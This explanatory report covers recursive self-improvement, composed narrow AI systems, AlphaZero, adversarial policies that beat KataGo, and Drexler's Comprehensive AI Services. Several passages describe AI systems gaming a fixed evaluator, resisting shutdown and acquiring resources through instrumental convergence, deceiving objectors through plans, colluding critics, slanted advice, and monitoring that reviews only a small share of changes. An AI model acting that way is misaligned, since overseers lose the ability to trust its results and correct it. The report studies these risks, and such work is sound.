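# Narrow superhuman AI, composed systems and recursive self-improvement

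## The two questions and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones again. Several systems that each do one thing could share this work, although the popular picture is of a single machine rewriting its own mind. For example, four AI systems could be joined in a loop, even though nobody built any of them to improve itself. A code writer drafts changes to the program that trains code writers. A theorem prover checks the drafts, for instance by proving that a faster version of a program still gives the same answers as the slow one. Training runs on chips that a chip designer laid out, and a test runner compares the new code writer with the old one. If the new one does better, it replaces the old one and the next round begins.

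Each of the four is a narrow component, meaning an AI system that people built for, or use for, one bounded kind of task, however well it does that task. Together they make a composed system, which is several components, sometimes including people, joined so that the output of one feeds another. The orchestrator is the part that splits up the tasks and assigns them. Each model usually has a scaffold around it, an ordinary program that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls what runs when.

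Two questions arise about such systems.

1. Can a composed system improve itself recursively even if nobody designed any of its parts to do so?
2. Can an AI system that is superhuman at its task, and does not improve itself, be benign?

A safety plan can fail on either question. If composed systems can improve recursively, keeping every component narrow is not enough to stop the whole system from improving. If a superhuman system can be dangerous without improving itself, a ban on self-improvement still leaves considerable danger.

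### Good's argument

Most discussion of RSI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put forward is only a few lines long, and it helps to lay out the steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
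3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's wording only implies the repetition in step 4. The philosopher David Chalmers states it explicitly in *The Singularity*, where each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", which is too strong, because the difficulty of each further improvement might grow faster than the machines' skill. He was also too confident about dates. In a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he forecast that such a machine would more probably than not exist within the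 twentieth century.

Good's argument does not require a machine to rewrite itself. After step 2, the only intellectual activity it relies on is designing machines. An ultraintelligent machine would also surpass people at law and poetry, but the argument doesn't use those abilities, so a process that surpassed people at machine design alone would set off the same chain. The designer and the thing it designs can also be different machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise interprets Good as describing feedback through technological development, in which no single program has to rewrite itself. Chalmers's version doesn't require self-rewriting either. It relies on an "extendible method", which the entry *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* defines as a method that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems.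 Such a method can belong to a laboratory as well as to a machine.

Good's all-round machine can, by definition, do whatever machine design turns out to involve, but four narrow components might not be able to. If building a better code writer also means deciding which research idea deserves a month of computing time, and no component can decide that, then a person has to, and the loop moves at that person's pace. The question about composed systems is therefore mainly about coverage, meaning whether narrow parts can together handle every step of the design work, or enough of it.

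In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) thought self-improvement could begin in a system well short of general intelligence, if it was much better at writing code than at other tasks. But Turchin still assumed a single machine, which would need to have a model of itself, have access to its own source code, and conclude that its goal calls for self-improvement. No component of the four-part loop needs to do any of this. The code writer can edit the training program like any other file, and the people who set up the loop supplied the goal. The engineer Eric Drexler later based an account of AI development on distributed improvement of this kind.

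### The loop

The four components run a loop of five steps, and so, with variations, do most systems that people describe as self-improving.

1. Propose a change. The code writer suggests a new way to order the training data.
2. Carry it out. The training program runs with the new ordering and produces a candidate.
3. Evaluate it. The test runner scores the candidate and the current code writer on the same tasks.
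4. Keep the change if the candidate did better; otherwise drop it.
5. Start the next round from the result.

Researchers divide the loop into slightly different steps. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "Improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a round as generating candidates, selecting one and committing it. They do not assume that a committed change improves either capability or safety. Whether it does depends on the evaluator, which is whatever scores a proposed change and so determines whether the change is kept.

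Evaluation can easily be the slow step. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 per cent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, or about a day on a home computer. If anything, this estimate is optimistic. In Turchin's example, the new version wins 5,050 games to 4,950, which is 50 more wins than an even score. If there are no draws, chance alone moves the win count by about 50 in 10,000 games. Chess is also an easy case because everyone agrees on who won.

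For self-improvement, keeping a change matters as much as finding it. A chatbot that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one has improved the answer, but the chatbot itself is unchanged for the next user.

A loop is closed when none of its steps requires a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, scoring is automatic, for instance by a proof checker, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all of the surveyed work has a human on the loop.

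Other papers use "closure" differently. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "operational closure" as the fraction of the potential gain that survives the whole development pipeline, so a laboratory full of people can have high closure if it checks and absorbs AI-written work efficiently. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls a loop "epistemically closed" to the extent that one family of models supplies its own training targets, evaluators and evidence, with no independent signal of correctness. The four-part loop could run for a year without people and still not be closed in this second sense, because a proof's validity does not depend on what the code writer's output looks like.

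A loop accelerates when comparable improvements arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. This can happen even with people at every step, and a closed loop can still become very slow.

### Terms that often get confused

Getting better at a task is the most common and least remarkable kind of improvement. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses the example of a chess engine with an endgame table, a stored list of results for positions with few pieces left. The table helps the engine play endgames better, but doesn't make it any better at producing chess engines. A faster program for generating endgame tables, however, would reduce the work of improving the engine.

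Self-modification means that a system changes its own code or weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network), whether or not the change improves anything. The standard example is the polymorphic virus, a malicious program that alters its own code without necessarily performing better. The example comes from a classification by Roman Yampolskiy, which *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes.

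Recursive improvement is a process whose improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests for it by asking whether a change, once kept, alters how the next improvement is made. Recursion alone is not a sign of great intelligence or danger, as a simple example from Sunehag shows. A procedure searching an unsorted catalogue divides the entries into groups as it goes and keeps the groups, so a later search can start from one of them. Over a chosen sequence of requests, each search takes less work than the one before because it uses the index that the previous search built.

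Sunehag also makes the idea exact. Write w(r, q) for the least work with which system r can produce an improvement of size q, given a fixed amount of outside information. Suppose system r₁ helped to produce its successor r₂. There is positive recursive gain if

w(r₂, q) < w(r₁, q),

or if r₂ can produce a larger improvement than r₁ could with the same work. Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that produced it. Without that rule the test would be too easy to pass, since any fixed score gets easier to reach from a closer starting point. There is a small corollary. If work comes in whole steps and an improvement of size q takes 1,000 of them at the outset, the cost can fall at most 999 times. A longer run of recursive gain has to move on to bigger improvements or draw on more outside information.

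Higher scores are not enough to meet this demanding standard. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can keep producing better agents with a fixed update strategy, and that these gains do not show that its ability to improve has increased.

RSI is recursive improvement in which AI does the work. In the strongest case, an AI system designs and builds its own successor. People disagree about what "self" means. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it in a purely structural sense, in which AI contributes to AI research and the results feed into the next round. By that standard, they think weak loops are arguably already running, and they give AI-assisted chip design as one example. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines RSI more narrowly, requiring an AI system to take part in modifying itself. Much of the disagreement depends on where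 one draws the system's boundary. If the system includes all four components, it has replaced one of its own parts, but if it is only the code writer, it has edited a training program that later produces a successor, and has not modified itself.

Improvement can accelerate without recursion, so acceleration is poor evidence of RSI. A company that doubles its staff and computers every year may improve its product faster and faster, even if the product doesn't help with the work. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while comparable advances take more and more total work, as long as resources grow fast enough.

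### What kind of system, and superhuman at what

"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system covers. A Go program is narrow, and a language model that drafts contracts, repairs code and translates Finnish is general. A general model can serve as a narrow component if the scaffold around it sends it only coding tasks. This is a weaker kind of narrowness, because the scaffold imposes the limit and somebody could probably remove that limit in an afternoon.

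The terms "tool" and "agent" describe how a system acts. A tool returns an output on request and then stops. An agent chooses and takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Either can be narrow or general. A program that plays a whole game of chess is a narrow agent, and a model that answers any question but does nothing else is a general tool. A small addition can turn a tool into an agent. Liu and colleagues describe an agent as mainly a model plus a "harness", their word for a scaffold, in continuing interaction with an environment. If a model only answers questions, adding a program that runs each answer as a computer command and feeds back the result can make the combination work as an agent, without changing the model itself.

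"Superhuman" means little without a task and a comparison group. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, as systems that are each superhuman in one domain. Their bar for general superintelligence is vastly higher and includes reliably beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Reliability also matters. Turchin notes that AlphaGo won its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol but failed badly in the fourth game. AlphaGo lost only one point for that failure, but a system that controls something dangerous might not get a second chance.

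### Two senses of benign

A system is benign in itself if it pursues no goals that its operators did not set and would reject. It is benign in use if it does not cause or substantially enable a catastrophe, whether through its users or as part of a larger system. This resembles Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between misalignment, where a system departs from the objectives people intended for it, and misuse, where a person has a harmful purpose and the system may follow it accurately.

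A protein-design tool could be superhuman at its task, have no goals of its own, and do nothing beyond answering each request correctly. If a user who wanted to kill as many people as possible asked it for a toxin that no known treatment can counter, it would supply a working design. A tool that is benign in itself can therefore still be dangerous in use. Better alignment, in the sense of following the user's intentions more faithfully, would make this danger worse.

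The harm does not require a malicious user either. The theorem prover in the four-part loop also has no goals of its own. If the loop eventually produces a dangerous code writer, the prover will have helped produce it, and inspecting the prover alone would have given no warning.

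## AlphaZero: a game player that improves itself

AlphaZero is a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It starts with the rules and plays at random, then becomes superhuman by playing against itself. No person reviews its changes, so the loop is closed. It is about the simplest self-improving system that works, and it has only played board games.

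### How the loop works

AlphaZero has two main parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, written **p**, and a forecast of the result, written v, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network doesn't look ahead, but the search does. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the parts work together:

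1. Search. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that few earlier simulations have tried. The network then forecasts the result from the position at the end of the line.
2. Move. The search returns **π**, the share of simulations that went through each available move. The program draws its move at random in those proportions, which keeps the games varied.
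3. Score. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Train. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

 l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small.
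5. Repeat with the updated network.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent. The simulations that try it keep reaching good positions, so the search returns to it, and 480 of the 800 simulations end up going through it. Training then pushes the network's probability from 5 per cent towards 60. When a similar position comes up later, the network gives the sacrifice a high probability from the start, so the search can spend most of its 800 simulations on the moves that follow and look further ahead with the same amount of computation. The forecasts at the ends of the lines have also become more accurate, so each simulation gives the search better information.

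Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had used the same pattern for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why each needs the other. A search can find a strong move in one position, but what it finds does not carry over to other positions, whereas a network can generalise. The game result z also matters because it does not come from the network's own forecasts. If the network learned only from searches that relied on those forecasts, it could keep reinforcing its own mistakes.

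AlphaZero keeps every update to its network without first testing whether it is an improvement, and relies on later games to correct the bad ones. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the best previous one only if it won 55 per cent of the games between them.

### Training time and match results

DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the self-play games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final results in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* (Yamashita, 2019) compared it with the preprint and found that the Go training run had grown from 34 hours and 21 million games to 13 days and 140 million games.

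| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Overtook an earlier program after | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 140 million | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

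Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi, games in which programs had already beaten human champions. The chess match wasn't on equal hardware, since AlphaZero ran on chips that Stockfish could not use. But AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and nobody seriously doubts that it was superhuman.

The number of games matters as much as the scores. In chess, AlphaZero finished about 1,360 games a second, so evaluation took very little time. At that rate, the 10,000-game comparison in Turchin's example, which would take a home computer a day, would take about seven seconds.

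### Why it stayed a game player

The rules of chess are an exact evaluator, because they never score a finished game wrongly. They are also complete, in the sense that winning is all anyone wants from a chess program. Training departed from the rules in small ways. The program scored very long games as draws. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) also describes a training run in which the program resigned most games once the network's forecast became bad enough, but played a fifth of the games to the end regardless.

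An exact evaluator lets a loop go far beyond its makers' skill, since they only need to be able to tell who won. But the loop is only pushed to get better at what the evaluator scores. Forty-four million games of chess contain practically no information about how to train neural networks. Most useful work has no evaluator this good, and people who run such a loop on computer programs, as DeepMind later did with AlphaEvolve, have to accept imperfect ones.

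AlphaZero is also limited to a fixed set of moves. Its chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. In Go it has 362 options, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Training changes the probabilities but doesn't add new kinds of action, so even a stronger player can't run a command or send a message.

Most importantly, nothing that AlphaZero learned changed how anyone builds AI systems. People chose the network's design, the search method and the training schedule, and training changed none of them. Learning chess didn't help with shogi, where a new copy had to start from random play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the algorithm, but each trained copy is narrow, and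 people had to apply the algorithm to each new game. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), acknowledged that systems with one highly developed skill often fail when the task changes slightly.

### Why the gains level off

AlphaZero does improve recursively in one sense, because a better network makes the search better, and a better search gives the network better examples to learn from. But its progress slowed instead of accelerating. In shogi, the first 110,000 training steps took it from random play to the level of Elmo. After another 590,000 steps it was winning 91.2 per cent of games against Elmo, a lead of about 400 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different thinking times, but the first stretch covered a far larger gap with less than a fifth of the steps. By Sunehag's measure,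 which is whether the next improvement of a given size takes less work, the later part of the run looks like the opposite of recursive gain.

One reason is that nobody can do better than perfect play. Chess players have long believed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and 839 of the 1,000 games against Stockfish were draws.

The learning signal also shrinks, because the network learns about moves from the difference between its own choices and the search's. Once **p** matches **π**, the second term of the loss no longer changes the network. With a larger network or a longer search there could be more to correct, but AlphaZero can't make either change itself.

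**p** and **π** can match well before the program plays perfectly. Suppose the network misjudges a certain kind of position, and 800 simulations aren't enough to expose the mistake. Its opponent in self-play is the same network and makes the same mistake, so it never steers the game towards such positions. The rules would score those games correctly, but the program never plays them, so it has no losses to learn from.

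### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, had a blind spot of this kind. It is open source and learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights and could only make legal moves.

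The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took only 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

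So they trained another adversary against the patched program, with 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

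This adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned its strategy from its game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Without further training, the same adversary also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those percentages are small, but a player that amateurs can beat should not be winning any games against such programs. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack on a replica of AlphaZero itself, which won 65 per cent of games when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

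KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games in one test. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the defended network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. It used a slightly different version of the same trick.

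Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences:

- **More training on known attack positions.** KataGo's developers had continued with this approach, and a new adversary won 56 per cent of games against their network of May 2024, even at 65,536 positions per move. A different adversary beat the December 2023 network 91 per cent of the time at 512 positions, with a trick that had nothing to do with rings.
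- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program could beat every earlier adversary. The last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move, and its training had taken about a quarter of the computing power spent on the defender.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, in case the older design was at fault. It lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack.

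The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and one new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Stopping a known attack also takes little compute. As of 2024, though, none of the defences could stop an opponent that was free to look for a new attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since it gives a program only one kind of opponent to learn from. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

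A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still make errors that a beginner would avoid. Its rating measures how well it does against its usual opponents, and is a poor guide to how it would do against one that was looking for its weaknesses. This matters for composed systems because a component that learns to score well is in effect looking for weaknesses in whatever does the scoring. If the code writer in a loop trains for long enough against one fixed test runner, it may find an exploit comparable to the ring, and its scores will rise without the code getting better.

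### From games to AI research

AlphaZero shows that self-improvement is not dangerous by itself. It changed its own weights, became superhuman and ran without human review, yet it was benign in both senses. It was safe because it could only choose moves in a game and because the skill it gained was of no use for building AI, so nobody had to give it good values.

A loop that improves AI research would have neither of these protections. It would have to write and run code, and its results would go into the next system. It would also lack an exact evaluator, since no rules determine which of two research ideas is better. That might make it slower than AlphaZero, or it might let errors build up unnoticed. The method has already moved beyond board games. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on the same cycle of search and imitation to train language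 models. AlphaZero's results don't show whether a loop that produced better AI research would speed up or level off, because getting better at chess never made AlphaZero better at designing learning algorithms.

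## Comprehensive AI Services: recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

A group of AI systems could get steadily better at building AI even if no member improves itself. AlphaZero, by contrast, improves itself but never gets better at building AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that improvement across such a group is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion and can also be the safer one.

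This arrangement is called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. It typically delivers a limited result, with limited resources, in a limited time. The services are comprehensive when together they cover every task that people want done, including developing new services. Drexler was arguing against the idea of a single agent with general abilities that rewrites itself until it outperforms everyone. He calls such a system an AGI agent. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

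### The argument

1. Progress in AI comes from research and development, which consists of many different tasks. Examples are designing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests), searching for better network designs and laying out chips.
2. These tasks are loosely coupled. Each uses results from the others, but a team can do one without mastering the rest.
3. None of them requires universal competence. A chip designer doesn't need to know how to build a benchmark.
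4. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do each of these, and people can hand them over one at a time.
5. Once AI does all of them, AI systems are developing the systems that do the developing, and the loop closes.
6. No step so far has needed a system that modifies itself or pursues goals of its own in the world. The process could produce such an agent, but it doesn't need one.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Drexler takes as a hypothesis. He works out what follows if AI can come to do any human task. Someone who doubts that AI will ever choose research directions well can accept the other steps and still expect people to remain part of the process. In 2019, Drexler conceded that people had to define the search spaces for that era's automated searches, and that basic innovations would depend on human insight for some time. He therefore describes a process that gradually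 approaches full recursion as the human share of the work shrinks. In the meantime, even a narrow automated search lets researchers test their ideas sooner.

Drexler concludes that a self-improving agent is strictly harder to build than a loosely connected set of AI services that does the same work. The agent would still have to design training algorithms, build benchmarks and run tests, and putting these tasks inside one system doesn't make them simpler. Its builders would also have to combine all these abilities into one tightly integrated system that runs on its own.

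Developers have another reason to keep learning out of the individual system, which is that they can pool experience from many systems. If a thousand self-driving cars send their records to one developer, the developer collects in a day what a single car would need almost three years to collect from its own trips. The developer can then train a new version, test it and send it to every car, so the software in each car improves without the car modifying itself.

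Some readers have missed how far Drexler's argument goes. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review* that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. Drexler expects nearly the opposite, because developers who keep automating the next task will eventually automate them all. AI laboratories now measure how much of their research AI does, so Alexander's guess now looks wrong.

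### A superhuman translator

The main example of a safe superhuman component is a translation service, which takes in text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. To translate better than any person, it would need some understanding of chemistry for a chemistry textbook, and of why people do what they do for a novel. Drexler thinks a translator could have superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering and still use it only to translate. As Alexander puts it, the system wouldn't even want to become better at translating.

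Such a translator has a narrow task but broad knowledge. Its safety has to come from limiting the task, because limiting its knowledge, an obvious way to keep an AI system safe, would make it a bad translator.

Developing a translator is a separate job from translating, and a separate system can do it. That system receives a body of text, a computing budget and a deadline, and delivers a translator. The training examples and the scoring method define good translation well enough that nobody has to write a formal definition. Building the system that develops translators is also a limited job.

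Translation is a favourable example, though, because the job ends when the text does, and developers can compare the output with millions of sentences that people have already translated. Running a company has no natural end, and people disagree about what counts as doing it well. Drexler expects many tasks to resemble translation, but calls it an open question how wide the range is.

### How services become general

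AI services for translation, chip design and theorem proving together still leave most tasks uncovered. Covering the rest requires a service that develops other services. Suppose a museum wants to date pottery fragments from photographs, and no existing service can do it. One component collects the curators' requirements, a second proposes a design, and a third trains the system on photographs of fragments whose age the museum knows. Others test the result and monitor how it performs in use. The components that built the new service haven't changed, but the collection of services can now do a task it couldn't do before. Drexler considers this open-ended ability to develop new abilities to be general intelligence, and he attributes it to the collection rather than to any single service.

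Something also has to decide which service gets which task. Drexler suggests a kind of map. A neural network turns the description of each task and each service into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and training makes the vectors of a task and a suitable service point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity between two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

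cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The score equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. With hundreds of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always score close to 0, so a score well above 0 indicates a real match. The pottery task would go to whichever service scored highest. If none scored well, the map would have a gap there, and the task would go to the slower service that develops new services.

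Coordination is then one more task for a service to perform. Drexler writes in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". Companies already work this way. No employee can do everything an aircraft manufacturer does, and the company doesn't need one who can. Alexander compares evolution, which had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, with engineers, who built the car, the crane and the gun as three machines.

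The map can be used to find a service for a task only once the task has been described. For a new project, a person or a machine first has to work out what the tasks are, and most of the critics' worries are about that part of the system.

### Why Drexler thinks services are safer

The classic worry about a very capable agent is that almost any long-term goal gives it the same dangerous subgoals. It would try to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't reach its goal, and to gain resources, because more resources nearly always help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine with the goal of playing the best possible chess turns everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

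These subgoals are useful only if the goal extends far enough into the future. A translator that has two seconds to finish a page gains nothing from a data centre it could acquire next year. Bostrom also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. People usually cite this as a reason for alarm, because a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a machine could also have a small one.

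Training can reinforce the limits. If developers score a service on its task and penalise it for the computing power it uses, training tends to strip out abilities that the task doesn't need, just as optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry forty passengers. According to Drexler, this works only if the service's goals are limited in space, time and scope, and the scoring penalises both resource use and side effects.

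Another part of the safety case is the separation of learning from use. People can't stop learning while they work, but a released AI system can be fixed software. Drexler asks readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who, because of a drug, can't form long-term memories. The scientist could still solve hard problems, but couldn't build up a plan from one day to the next. Keeping the software fixed also means the version in use is the one the developers tested.

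Services can also check each other, with one set proposing answers and another looking for faults in them. If ten critics each have an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting a particular deception, at least one of them will spot it about 97 per cent of the time. The critics might collude with the proposers, but Drexler replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly, and hard among many different systems that keep no memory of earlier rounds, when a single defector can expose the scheme.

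The 97 per cent figure holds only if the critics' mistakes are independent. If all ten critics are copies of one model, they may share a blind spot, as KataGo and its self-play opponent did, and the chance of catching the deception could stay near 30 per cent. Drexler's answer in 2023 was that developers can make copies of a language model differ through further training and different instructions. That should help somewhat, but copies with a common origin may still make the same mistakes.

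Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow the loop down, so competition need not push it out. He distinguishes between participating in the research by doing one of its steps, guiding it by setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring it by watching for trouble and stepping in. Only participation slows the loop. Basic research also yields algorithms and tools rather than actions in the world, so he thinks it can run fast with little human involvement. People would concentrate on applications, where finding out what users want is already part of the job.

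This is less reassuring than it sounds, because monitors outside the loop don't review each change. If the loop keeps a thousand changes a day and the monitors have time to study twenty, they study only 2 per cent of the changes. Drexler says that later experience and research would have to settle what the monitors should look for.

### The dangers he lists

Drexler does not claim that services are safe by nature. His list of risks includes these:

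- **Dangerous agents become easier to build.** Services that can develop any AI system can also develop a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals.
- **Bad actors gain power.** The same services are available for intentional harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet.
- **Ordinary uses disrupt society.** One person's useful service can threaten another's job, privacy or military security.
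- **People welcome things that harm them.** AI can make games more addictive and messages more appealing whether or not they are true.
- **Services combine badly.** Connected services could begin to behave like an agent although nobody intended it. Later work on "patchwork AGI", general ability that arises from a network of limited agents, takes up this possibility.

In one of his examples, a learning system could cause harm without improving itself. The system has access to the internet, including other AI services, and is set to maximise the money that flows into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make sure they do.

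Drexler also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks AGI agents will probably arrive "unless actively prevented". He hopes services will reach a superhuman level first and that people will use them to prepare. One set of services would invent attacks, another would design defences, and governments would put strong defences in place before the first dangerous agent appeared. Security services would then treat an agent with hostile goals as one more threat to contain.

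### Could services compete with a single system?

Richard Ngo's main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are easier to make safe but hard to combine into something that can keep up with a single unified agent.

One of Ngo's examples was writing his own critique, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays could divide that work, since each would constantly need the other's information. Ngo accepts that a capable AI system might have parts, but he thinks that parts and connections a system learns for itself will outperform parts that people can understand and connections that people have designed. Calling the learned parts services doesn't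 make the whole system any safer if nobody can say what each part does, and in that loose sense each lobe of the human brain would be a service too.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of the model, had a similar doubt. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had repeatedly replaced carefully structured systems with one network trained end to end, from raw input to final result. Shah expected this to continue wherever there was enough data and computing power.

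Drexler replies that end-to-end training works when there is one task and one measure of success. It is unclear what single score could measure both skilful driving and witty conversation. Parts that developers train separately can also be more reliable. Driving data rarely includes children chasing balls into the road, but children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a car that draws on a separate model of human behaviour may be better prepared. He adds that an agent with many abilities needs some mechanism to connect them, and that the same mechanism could presumably connect services.

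Drexler cites a translation system that Google researchers described in 2017, in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts came to specialise during training, although nobody had given them specialities. Drexler takes this as a sign that division of labour is natural in intelligent systems. It may well be, but here the division arose inside a single trained system, which Ngo would also have predicted.

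Shah later described a shifting balance between structured and single systems. At any given time, structured systems handle the hardest tasks AI can do. As data and computing power grow, single systems take over those tasks, and people build new structured systems for harder ones. This account seems closer to what has happened than either side's original position. It implies that the most advanced research may rely on composed systems for a long time, even if no particular one lasts.

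### The orchestrator

Even if each service is safe and limited, something still has to combine them for new tasks. Ngo thinks this overseer, which this report calls an orchestrator, could be the dangerous part. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman skill at planning. It would also have to follow complex plans, possibly for years, so it couldn't have the two-second limit that keeps the translator harmless. If the orchestrator had goals of its own, it could pursue them through individually harmless services.

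Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the orchestrator into limited services as well. Even then, the disagreement would still depend on whether divided systems can compete.

In a discussion of the model, Shah sketched how an orchestrator might be divided. One service thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Neither has a long-term goal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why this would help, since a planner that works for only an hour could still produce a plan to cure cancer that involves deceiving everyone who might object. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals had moved from the service into the plan. He still thought this was an improvement, because people or other services can read a plan before anyone acts on it.

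A planner might also slant its advice so that people accept it. Drexler's answer depends on how developers score the advice. Let V be the value of a plan if the client follows it, and P the probability that the client does. Suppose an honest description of the best plan gives V = 10 and P = 0.5, a flattering pitch for a worse plan gives V = 8 and P = 0.9, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. An adviser trained to optimise results will choose the pitch, because its P × V is 7.2, compared with 5 for the honest description. An adviser trained to optimise results on the condition that the client follows the advice compares only V, so it chooses the honest description and has no incentive to raise P.

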